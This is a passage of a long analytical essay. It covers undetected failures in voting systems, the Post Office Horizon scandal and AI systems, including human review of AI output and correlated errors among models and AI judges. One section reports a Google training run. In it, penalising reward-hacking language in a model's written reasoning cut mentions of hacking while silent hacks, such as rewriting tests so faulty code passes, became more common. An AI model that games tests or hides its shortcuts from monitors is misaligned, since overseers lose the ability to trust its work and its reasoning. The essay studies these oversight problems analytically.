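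The sub-postmasters had one independent record, their own hand count of the cash. It showed that the cash did not match the computer's figure, but not which was wrong. Finding out would have required a separate record of the transactions, such as customers' receipts or the banks' own figures.

### The cases compared

| Case | Votes or people affected | Who noticed, and when | Could anyone prove it? | Was it corrected? |
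|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaerbeek, 2003 | 4,096 surplus votes | Officials, the same night | Yes, but not what caused it | Yes, by rereading the cards |
| Washington, DC, 2010 | Every vote in a mock election | Officials, after nearly two business days and a deliberate clue | Yes | The city dropped online return before the real election |
| New South Wales, 2015 | About 66,000 votes exposed, none known to be altered | Outside researchers, during voting | The flaw, yes; whether anyone used it, no | Only for later voters |
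| Switzerland, 2019 | No votes | Outside researchers, within weeks of the code's release | Yes | Swiss Post withdrew the system |
| Northampton County, 2019 | Nearly all of one candidate's 26,000 votes | People following the results, the same night | Yes, from the paper | Yes, overnight |
| New South Wales, 2021 | Enough missing voters to put three contests in doubt | Voters and officials, the same day | Yes | Yes, by new elections in 2022 |
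| Basel-Stadt, 2026 | 2,048 votes | Officials, three days before voting day | The loss, yes; the cause was still open in June | No |
| Horizon, from 1999 | About 10,000 people eligible for compensation | Sub-postmasters, at once, but each saw only one branch | Yes, in court after 20 years | Partly, by quashing convictions and paying compensation |

Enguehard and Lehn's prediction about magnitude holds up well, as every fault affected many cases or could have. Visibility varied much more, depending mainly on what people saw. They noticed faults within hours or days when results were impossible or voters could not get in, but took longer, or needed outside experts, when the output looked normal. Corrections were quickest in Schaerbeek and Northampton, where officials could go back to an earlier record of each vote.

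### What a list of known failures leaves out

A table like this includes only failures that somebody detected. Most of the elections in it had obvious problems, but that would be true even if most electronic failures were invisible.

Suppose that a paper system and an electronic system each fail 100 times. If observers detect half of the paper failures and 5% of the electronic ones, the published record will list 50 paper failures and 5 electronic ones. The electronic system will look ten times as reliable, although both fail equally often. Anyone who knew the detection rates could calculate the true numbers, since 50 ÷ 0.5 and 5 ÷ 0.05 are both 100. In practice, people know only the recorded counts and argue about the detection rates and the true totals.

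A clean record neither proves that internet voting is safe nor suggests hidden fraud, because a system would have one whether it never failed or its failures went undetected. Records of paper voting also miss cases, such as postal ballots that a careful thief took a few at a time.

The list of known failures also depends on how closely people have examined each system. Swiss Post published its code and invited people to attack its voting system, so the public knows about more of its flaws than about those of systems whose code is secret. A system may therefore have more known flaws because it received more scrutiny, not because its software is worse. Horizon would have looked like a success in 2005, when the Post Office was still blaming individual sub-postmasters for the shortfalls the system showed.

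### Evidence that could fill the gap

The most direct remedy is to check elections that nobody suspects. If officials chose elections at random and recounted the paper ballots, the share of wrong results among them would estimate the share among all elections with usable paper. If 300 such recounts found no wrong results, officials could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. This method needs a trustworthy record to recount, which internet voting usually lacks.

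Where there is no such record, testers can measure the detection rate by planting faults in a realistic trial, without telling staff which ones or when, and counting how many staff find. If staff found 12 out of 60, the detection rate would be 20%, and five known failures in real use would suggest about 25 in total. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones. Washington's trial was in effect one such test, but a single intrusion is not enough to estimate a rate.

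Having two teams search the same system separately can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But if both teams look in the same places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Haines and Haenni found the same Swiss flaw as Lewis and colleagues, but this is therefore only weak evidence that few others remained.

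French officials record the gap between votes and signatures whether people vote on paper or by computer, so the two methods can be compared without an experiment. Sibaud (2026), in a post called *Mediapart*, quotes a report on France's 2024 elections that found 3.5 to 4.5 times as many discrepancies, on average, where people voted by computer. This comparison largely avoids the selection problem because it does not start from a list of scandals.

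The French figure is evidence against the idea that machines make this part of an election more accurate, but the towns that use voting computers may differ from the others in ways that affect how carefully people sign the register. A discrepancy may also mean only that someone signed and left without completing a vote. Even when the totals match, some votes may have gone to the wrong candidate.

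## Whether replacing a human check with AI hides failures

Officials in Schaerbeek and Northampton County noticed faults because the totals were impossible. AI systems increasingly produce diagnoses, summaries and advice, where a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one. Often only a person who knows the case and looks at it would notice the mistake. An organisation can lose that check by letting the AI system decide alone, or by showing the reviewer little except the system's output.

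### What a person who looks at each case contributes

Suppose an insurer's AI system gets 3% of claims wrong, and a clerk who checks every claim catches two thirds of the mistakes, so 1% of claims go out wrong. If the insurer buys a system that gets 0.8% wrong and stops using the clerk, its customers are slightly better off. But the clerk's corrections also showed the insurer how often the system failed. If the new system's error rate later rose to 5%, a clerk would be correcting more than three claims in a hundred, up from about one in two hundred, and somebody would probably ask why. Without a clerk, the insurer depends on complaints, and customers who are overpaid may not complain.

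People also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. A clerk checking amounts might see that claims from five different towns include a photograph of the same dented car. An AI system could look for repeated photographs too, but perhaps only after somebody had thought to check for them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this limit for food benefits in the United States. In one version, people review only the cases that an AI system flags. Even if the system flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors, compared with 27 if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The simulation assumes that the system cannot detect some kinds of error, so it shows the effect of such blind spots but not how common they are.

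Omissions are especially easy to miss. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write up medical appointments, points out that whoever checks the draft has to notice that something is absent. A doctor who saw the patient may remember the chest pain that the draft leaves out, but someone who reads only the draft has no memory of the appointment to compare it with. AI reviewers can have the same difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions.

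A person who checks a record can also testify about it later. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested AI drafts of the notes that doctors write when patients leave an emergency department. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in. If the patient later sued, the doctor who treated her could testify that there was no splint. If no doctor had looked at the draft, the false entry would have become part of the official record, and the next doctor would have had little reason to doubt it.

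People are an imperfect standard, however. The same audit found six omissions in the AI drafts, and when the physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the item the AI had omitted.

### Failures that users did not mention

The only person who checks a chatbot's advice is usually the person who asked for it. Potts and Sudhof studied how often these users give any sign that an answer has failed. They took 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 from WildChat, a public collection. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names.

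Reviewing even one conversation thoroughly could require a lot of research, so Potts and Sudhof gave the work to AI models. Three models tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, then used the tags to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
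|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible: the user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

About 63% of the conversations therefore contained a failure, and a company that relied on users' reactions would have seen signs of trouble in only a fifth of those. The most common kind of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed. Two other common kinds were the "silent mismatch", in which the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a slightly different question, and the "confidence trap", in which it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

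The 63% includes answers that were inadequate or missed the user's goal, as well as false ones. People did not check most of the labels. When GPT-5.4 labelled a sample of 10,000 conversations from the same tags, it agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 in 94% of cases, but two AI models can make the same mistake. Potts and Sudhof reply that their annotators are much more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models whose answers they judged, which makes the labels more believable but does not confirm them.

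The 79% is harder to interpret. Most of the conversations consisted of one message and one answer, so the transcript ended before the user could react. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is still large but suggests that part of the silence comes from how people use chatbots. Some silent users will also have recognised a bad answer and left.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

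The first of these results is encouraging, although Claude Opus 4.6 was now judging its own answers and those of similarly capable models, so it may have missed more mistakes. We can learn very little from the second result, because users never saw the new answers and so could not react to them. The rerun is therefore evidence that failures have become rarer, but not that people still fail to notice them.

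### Whether active users make failures visible

If users' silence hides failures, users who question the answers should expose more of them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined about 27,000 conversations from a later version of WildChat, 1,000 for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. An AI model rated each user's fluency, meaning how skilfully they worked with the chatbot. The most fluent users refined their requests and assessed the answers critically, while the least fluent mostly accepted them.

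The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof call this a paradox and partly attribute it to task difficulty. The most fluent users' tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, while the least fluent users' averaged 1.5.

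Converting the percentages into conversations gives a less flattering picture of the fluent users:

| Per 100 conversations | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures only | 38 | 3 |
| Both visible and invisible failures | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| Invisible failures only | 14 | 21 |
| No failure detected | 36 | 76 |

About 26% of the fluent users' conversations contained an invisible failure, meaning something wrong that the user did not react to, compared with about 21% for the least fluent users. The fluent users caught far more failures, but they also attempted harder tasks.

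The study does not establish that active checking makes failures visible, because its two measures overlap. A failure counts as visible if the user pushes back, and pushing back is also the sort of behaviour that earns a high fluency rating. Causation may also run the other way, since a user who gets a bad answer may ask for changes, and the AI annotator may then rate that user as fluent for asking. Potts and Sudhof ran a regression that controlled for conversation length and task complexity, and fluency still predicted visible failures. That rules out some other explanations, but it does not remove the overlap between the two measures.

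In the regression, failures were also less visible in more complex tasks, where users may find it harder to tell whether an answer is right. In their first study, Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. They suggest that these users are often experts who can easily verify the result. If a chatbot writes code that doesn't run, the programmer gets an error message that the chatbot didn't write. Someone asking about the side effects of two medicines gets no such message, however sceptical they are.

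### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can avoid the overlap by planting errors. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Experts checked the system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

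Those rates would make rare errors hard to manage. If 10% of 1,000 ratings were wrong, the experts would raise 134 objections, 44 of them justified. If only 1% were wrong, they would raise about 103, with only four or five justified. An organisation might reasonably stop reading objections if so few were justified.

The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the system's output was wrong. Someone who looked only at their final ratings would not have known that they had noticed the errors.

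*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations help doctors judge an AI system's advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions without help. After each answer, they saw the AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

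On average, then, the doctors were better off with the system. But when it contradicted a doctor who was right, the result depended heavily on the citations:

| The system was wrong and the doctor had been right | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thought no source supported the system | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Doctor thought at least one source supported the system | 23 | 8 (35%) |

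The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a convincing source may have been more likely to appear when the doctor was already unsure. But the citations were there to help doctors check the system, and when they appeared to support a wrong answer, most doctors gave up a correct one. Explanations may not solve this either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

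The order of the steps also affects whether failures can be detected. Chanda and colleagues could count the 23 harmful changes and the 110 improvements because each doctor had recorded an answer before seeing the system's. In a clinic where doctors see the advice first, the record would contain only the final answer, and nobody could tell whether the advice had made it better or worse.

Other studies show that human review of AI output can work well. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians who reviewed those notes could check them against other knowledge, and a garbled drug name is easier to spot than a fluent mistake.

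AI can also improve a human check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review default judgments, in which a court rules against somebody who has not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewer must check whether the plaintiff's papers meet each legal requirement. People who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24 to 34% faster than people who worked alone. Many of these requirements concern what the papers contain, so a reviewer can often check them by reading the cited page. A medical source may be accurate and relevant without showing what is wrong with a particular patient, which may be why citations misled the doctors.

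### Better systems may get weaker checks

Reviewers have good reason to read carefully when drafts are often poor. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real trials, clinicians almost always needed to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. As systems improve, reviewers find fewer mistakes and have less reason to look. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical AI, warns that high accuracy can therefore make people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

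An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how this can happen without laziness. An AI model reviewed another model's drafts and could look up facts to check them. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each undetected error as 10 hours lost. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

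When the researchers fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught more errors the more it looked:

| Lookups | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

When the reviewer could choose, it almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched near the error rate at which a full check stopped being worthwhile. Suppose it switches at exactly 4.5%. If 6% of drafts contain an error, it checks them all and no errors get through. If a better model reduces the error rate to 4%, the reviewer checks nothing, and undetected errors rise from zero to four in every hundred drafts.

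The reviewer's choice is still sensible on the figures it was given, because a 4% error rate wastes an average of 24 minutes per draft, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. But nobody would then be checking drafts if the error rate rose again. The experiment tested one AI model and doesn't directly show how people would behave. They may be more willing to check part of a draft. But a manager comparing the cost of reviewers with the cost of errors would face the same calculation and would need a recent estimate of the error rate.

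### Google's accidental penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. People who don't have time to check all of a model's work can read its reasoning instead, which may reveal shortcuts. In training, for example, a model might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes, and so earn a good score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed a small training run outside any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's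 solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model took silently would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Hacking terms fell by more than half, perhaps because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention. Someone who counted only those terms would have concluded that mentioned shortcuts had fallen just as much and that the problem was shrinking.

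In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. However, the training runs compared were small, and the features Google counted in the solutions suggest hacking but don't prove it.

The model under test produces its own reasoning, so that reasoning is not an independent record. Penalising the model for what its reasoning contains is like fining employees for reporting their own mistakes, which makes reports rarer whether or not the employees make fewer mistakes. Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions, where a shortcut can leave traces even if the model never mentions it.

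### A trial that waited for the missed cancers

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram taken for breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial tested having AI take over part of that work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

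When radiologists miss a cancer, the woman receives a normal result, so nobody notices the mistake that day. But many missed cancers cause symptoms before her next screening, and doctors call cancers diagnosed in that period interval cancers. Some interval cancers developed only after the screening, so no reader could have found them, but random assignment should divide those about equally between the groups. A higher rate of interval cancers in one group would therefore be evidence that its screening missed more.

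| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a normal result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not prove a reduction. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). On its own, it would be weaker evidence of a benefit, because sensitivity can rise when screening finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

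MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can reduce human checking without a large rise in hidden failures, and that it can detect whether such a rise has occurred. The trial removed the second reading from some cases, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, so it does not show what happens without any human check. Average results can also hide a fault that affects few women. Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density, but a trial with fewer than 200 interval cancers could easily miss a problem confined to one type of scanner.

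In the trial, the human check that AI partly replaced was two radiologists working without AI. They missed about a quarter of the cancers, by the trial's definition, and those misses were just as invisible at the time as any the software caused.

### Why researchers could count some failures and not others

Several of these studies included a human reviewer, but counting the failures depended on having a separate record to check against, not on the reviewer's presence. The experts who rated teaching videos overlooked more than half of the planted errors, and the researchers knew exactly how many were missed because they had planted them. Chanda and colleagues had the doctors' first answers, the Swedish researchers had cancers that came to light later, and Google had the solutions to compare with the reasoning. The chatbot conversations had no separate record of what the user needed or what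 happened afterwards, so Potts and Sudhof had to rely on AI models' judgement of the transcripts.

These results favour the third view over the substitution claim, but in most of these studies the independent record existed because researchers had created it for the study. In practice, few people who use an AI system at work write down their own answer first, and no one plants errors in a customer's chatbot conversation. An organisation that replaces a human check with AI and arranges no other check is in a position much closer to the chatbot company's than to the Swedish researchers'.

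Outcomes can become harder to learn from once everybody uses the new system, even when they come to light without anyone arranging it. If all Swedish women had AI-supported screening, doctors would still diagnose interval cancers, but there would be no double-reading group for comparison. A rise in their rate from 1.55 to 1.76 per 1,000 could come from a faulty update, less careful radiologists or a change in the women who attend. The evidence is also slow to arrive. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021 and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, by which time a hospital might be using a different version of the software.

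A screening programme could deal with the first problem by continuing to give a small random group of women standard double reading, though a small group would reveal only large differences. When no later outcome shows whether an answer was right, as with much everyday advice, a company could ask experts to answer a random sample of questions before they see the AI system's answers. Both would use some of the working time that the AI system was meant to save.

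## Whether AI systems fail together

Having a second AI system review the first one's answers is cheaper than asking experts, but it helps only if the second system can detect the first one's mistakes. If both systems make the same mistakes, they will agree on wrong answers, and nobody will have a reason to check them.

AI systems can share failures in three ways. Many organisations may use one model, so a single mistake reaches all of them, as Geer and his co-authors feared with Windows. Different companies' models may make similar mistakes, so switching suppliers or consulting several models helps less than expected. And an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks.

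### What a second check adds

Suppose that one check misses a share a of errors and another misses a share b. The chance that both miss the same error is:

P(both miss) = a × b + covariance

The covariance between two checks' misses is zero if the checks miss errors independently, and positive if they tend to miss the same ones. It equals r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)), where a and b are the checks' miss rates and r is the correlation between their misses. If each check misses 10% of errors, the chance that both miss an error is 0.01 + 0.09r.

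| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The two miss rates are the same in every row, so testing each check separately cannot reveal the correlation. An organisation has to run both checks on the same errors and count how many both miss. If it multiplies the miss rates instead, it will expect 10 errors in every 1,000 to get through, but 64 will if the correlation is 0.6.

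### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers calculated the method's reliability by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently. Some also proposed testing programs by comparing them and treating an answer as correct if two versions agreed, but this test would miss a fault common to both.

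For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

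Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have been expected on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Some common faults involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

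Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could not assume programs would fail independently, but they did not conclude that voting among programs was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that, in the same experiment's data, groups of three programs that took the majority answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

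### Why separate work is not enough

The students had not copied from each other, so something else made their programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee proposed an explanation in 1985, which Littlewood and colleagues set out. Some inputs are harder than others. Call the difficulty of an input θ, the chance that a program chosen at random from all those a team might write would fail on it. Two separate teams fail independently on any given input, so the chance that both fail on it is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

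P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so even perfectly separate teams will fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same reasoning applies to checkers. Suppose that 80% of errors are so obvious that no checker misses them, and that each checker independently misses half of the other 20%, the hard errors. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors. With two checkers, a quarter of the hard errors get past both, which is 5% of all errors. If the checkers' misses were independent across all errors, only 1% would get past both.

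Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B. The difficulty of an input can then differ between the methods:

P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

This covariance can be negative. If the second checker misses half of a separate 20% of errors and catches all the others, each checker still misses 10%, but no error gets past both. Methods chosen to have different weaknesses can therefore miss fewer errors together than methods that fail independently.

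Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying on such a negative correlation in a real system, since the one they know of comes from a rather contrived experiment. A very different method may also miss so many errors that a good method is better paired with a second copy of itself. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and two colleagues apply similar mathematics to fault-finding techniques and conclude that the value of combining them depends on how well each works and how far they depend on each other. The best partner for a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may therefore not be another language model. A simple program that adds up an invoice again will miss most kinds of error, but it will probably catch arithmetic mistakes that two language models might both overlook.

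### AI programmers given the same task

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

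Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. The specification required programs to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and the pairwise overlaps that Ron and colleagues report imply that 16 of the 21 failed on exactly the same inputs. These programs came from different companies' tools and were written in different languages.

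Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. It worked well against unusual faults. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. But voting could not remove a fault that two of the three programs shared. It therefore tends to leave the failures on which the systems agree, and comparing their answers would not reveal those either.

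### When models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow the same comparison on a much larger scale. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One dataset, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, contained 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, pairs of the 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors on average, compared with 13% by chance.

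Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore fail less often, but their remaining failures may coincide more. However, agreement above the level expected from random choice is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people would not choose among them at random either.

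Kim and colleagues also examined what happens when one model, the judge, grades another using its own answers as the answer key. Suppose that on 100 questions the judge is right on 80, the other model is right on 60, and both are wrong on 15. Both are then right on 55. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 (60%), the judge marks those 9 as correct, and the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. If they gave the same wrong answer on only 5 of the 15, the score would be 60, because those 5 would offset the 5 right answers that the judge marked wrong.

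In the real data, every AI judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it could not mark a right answer as correct when it had got the question wrong itself. A company that uses an AI judge to estimate how often its chatbot fails may therefore get a figure that is too low.

### A job applicant whom every firm rejects

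Shared errors can also affect people who deal with several organisations. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If all the firms use one model, the same three quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got none. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

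Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and the result changes when the simulation includes hiring. In a second version, each firm filled one post and applicants chose among their offers. Applicants who found a job were most likely to get one they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because the most popular applicants received several offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when they ranked at random, so sharing a model helped people who could apply to only a few firms.

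The firms themselves did worst when they all used one model chosen at random. They did best with each company's latest model, although these were more alike than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more than variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system need not be less accurate than separate ones. In its simulations, firms hired the best candidates when they all shared a system that combined several models' ratings, and did almost as well with separate models. But an applicant whom the combined system underrates would still have no other firm to try, and no firm would see a rival hire that person and have reason to question the rating.

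### How many independent opinions a group is worth

With more than two systems, researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of independent ones. If N votes are equally reliable and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)r) times what it would be if they were independent. The group is therefore worth this many independent votes:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

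As N grows, this approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million votes are worth only two.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which traded on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies can give different answers because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies did hardly any better, and the group was no more accurate than a single copy.

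One cause was preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better-rated one. In a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released at each stage of training, this step raised the correlation between the failures of a model's copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78% in the larger version. Using different models reduced the correlation to 0.40. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all these figures because models learn such misconceptions from much the same text.

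Larger models from different companies can also make closely correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" on average, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the bias.

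However, Spiro's measure exaggerates the similarity, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any view about the world.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the group. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten AI judges that compared pairs of answers, and found that changing the model family, the instruction style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors.

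| Group of AI systems | Average correlation | Worth how many independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten forecasters from different models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Three companies' forecasters (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges of paired answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | About 0.2 | 3.5 |

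The tasks and measures differ too much for the rows to show which group is the most diverse. But every group's effective size is well below its nominal size, and this shortfall matters most when the systems agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. An organisation that asked people to check only disagreements would have missed all 29 errors.

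### How much agreement to expect anyway

These studies measure agreement against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Kim and colleagues' chance rate doesn't account for question difficulty, even though any two models will tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, reanalysed the same leaderboards using a separate difficulty for each question. In the HELM data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

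But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models get a question wrong because they share a misconception, the analysis will attribute the errors to the question's difficulty. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, but it returned when they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

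Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations for the HELM data. In the Hugging Face data, which covers a wider variety of developers, the models formed two groups that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the similarity is real.

This objection matters little to someone deciding whether to add an AI checker. In the earlier example, 5% of errors get past both checkers, whether because those errors are hard to catch or because the checkers had similar training. Knight and Leveson also noted that in operation it does not matter why programs fail on the same input. The objection matters much more for the substitution claim, which is about what changes when machines replace people. If some errors are hard for everybody, two people would also have missed them, and replacing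 one of those people with an AI system may let few additional errors through.

### Whether people fail together less

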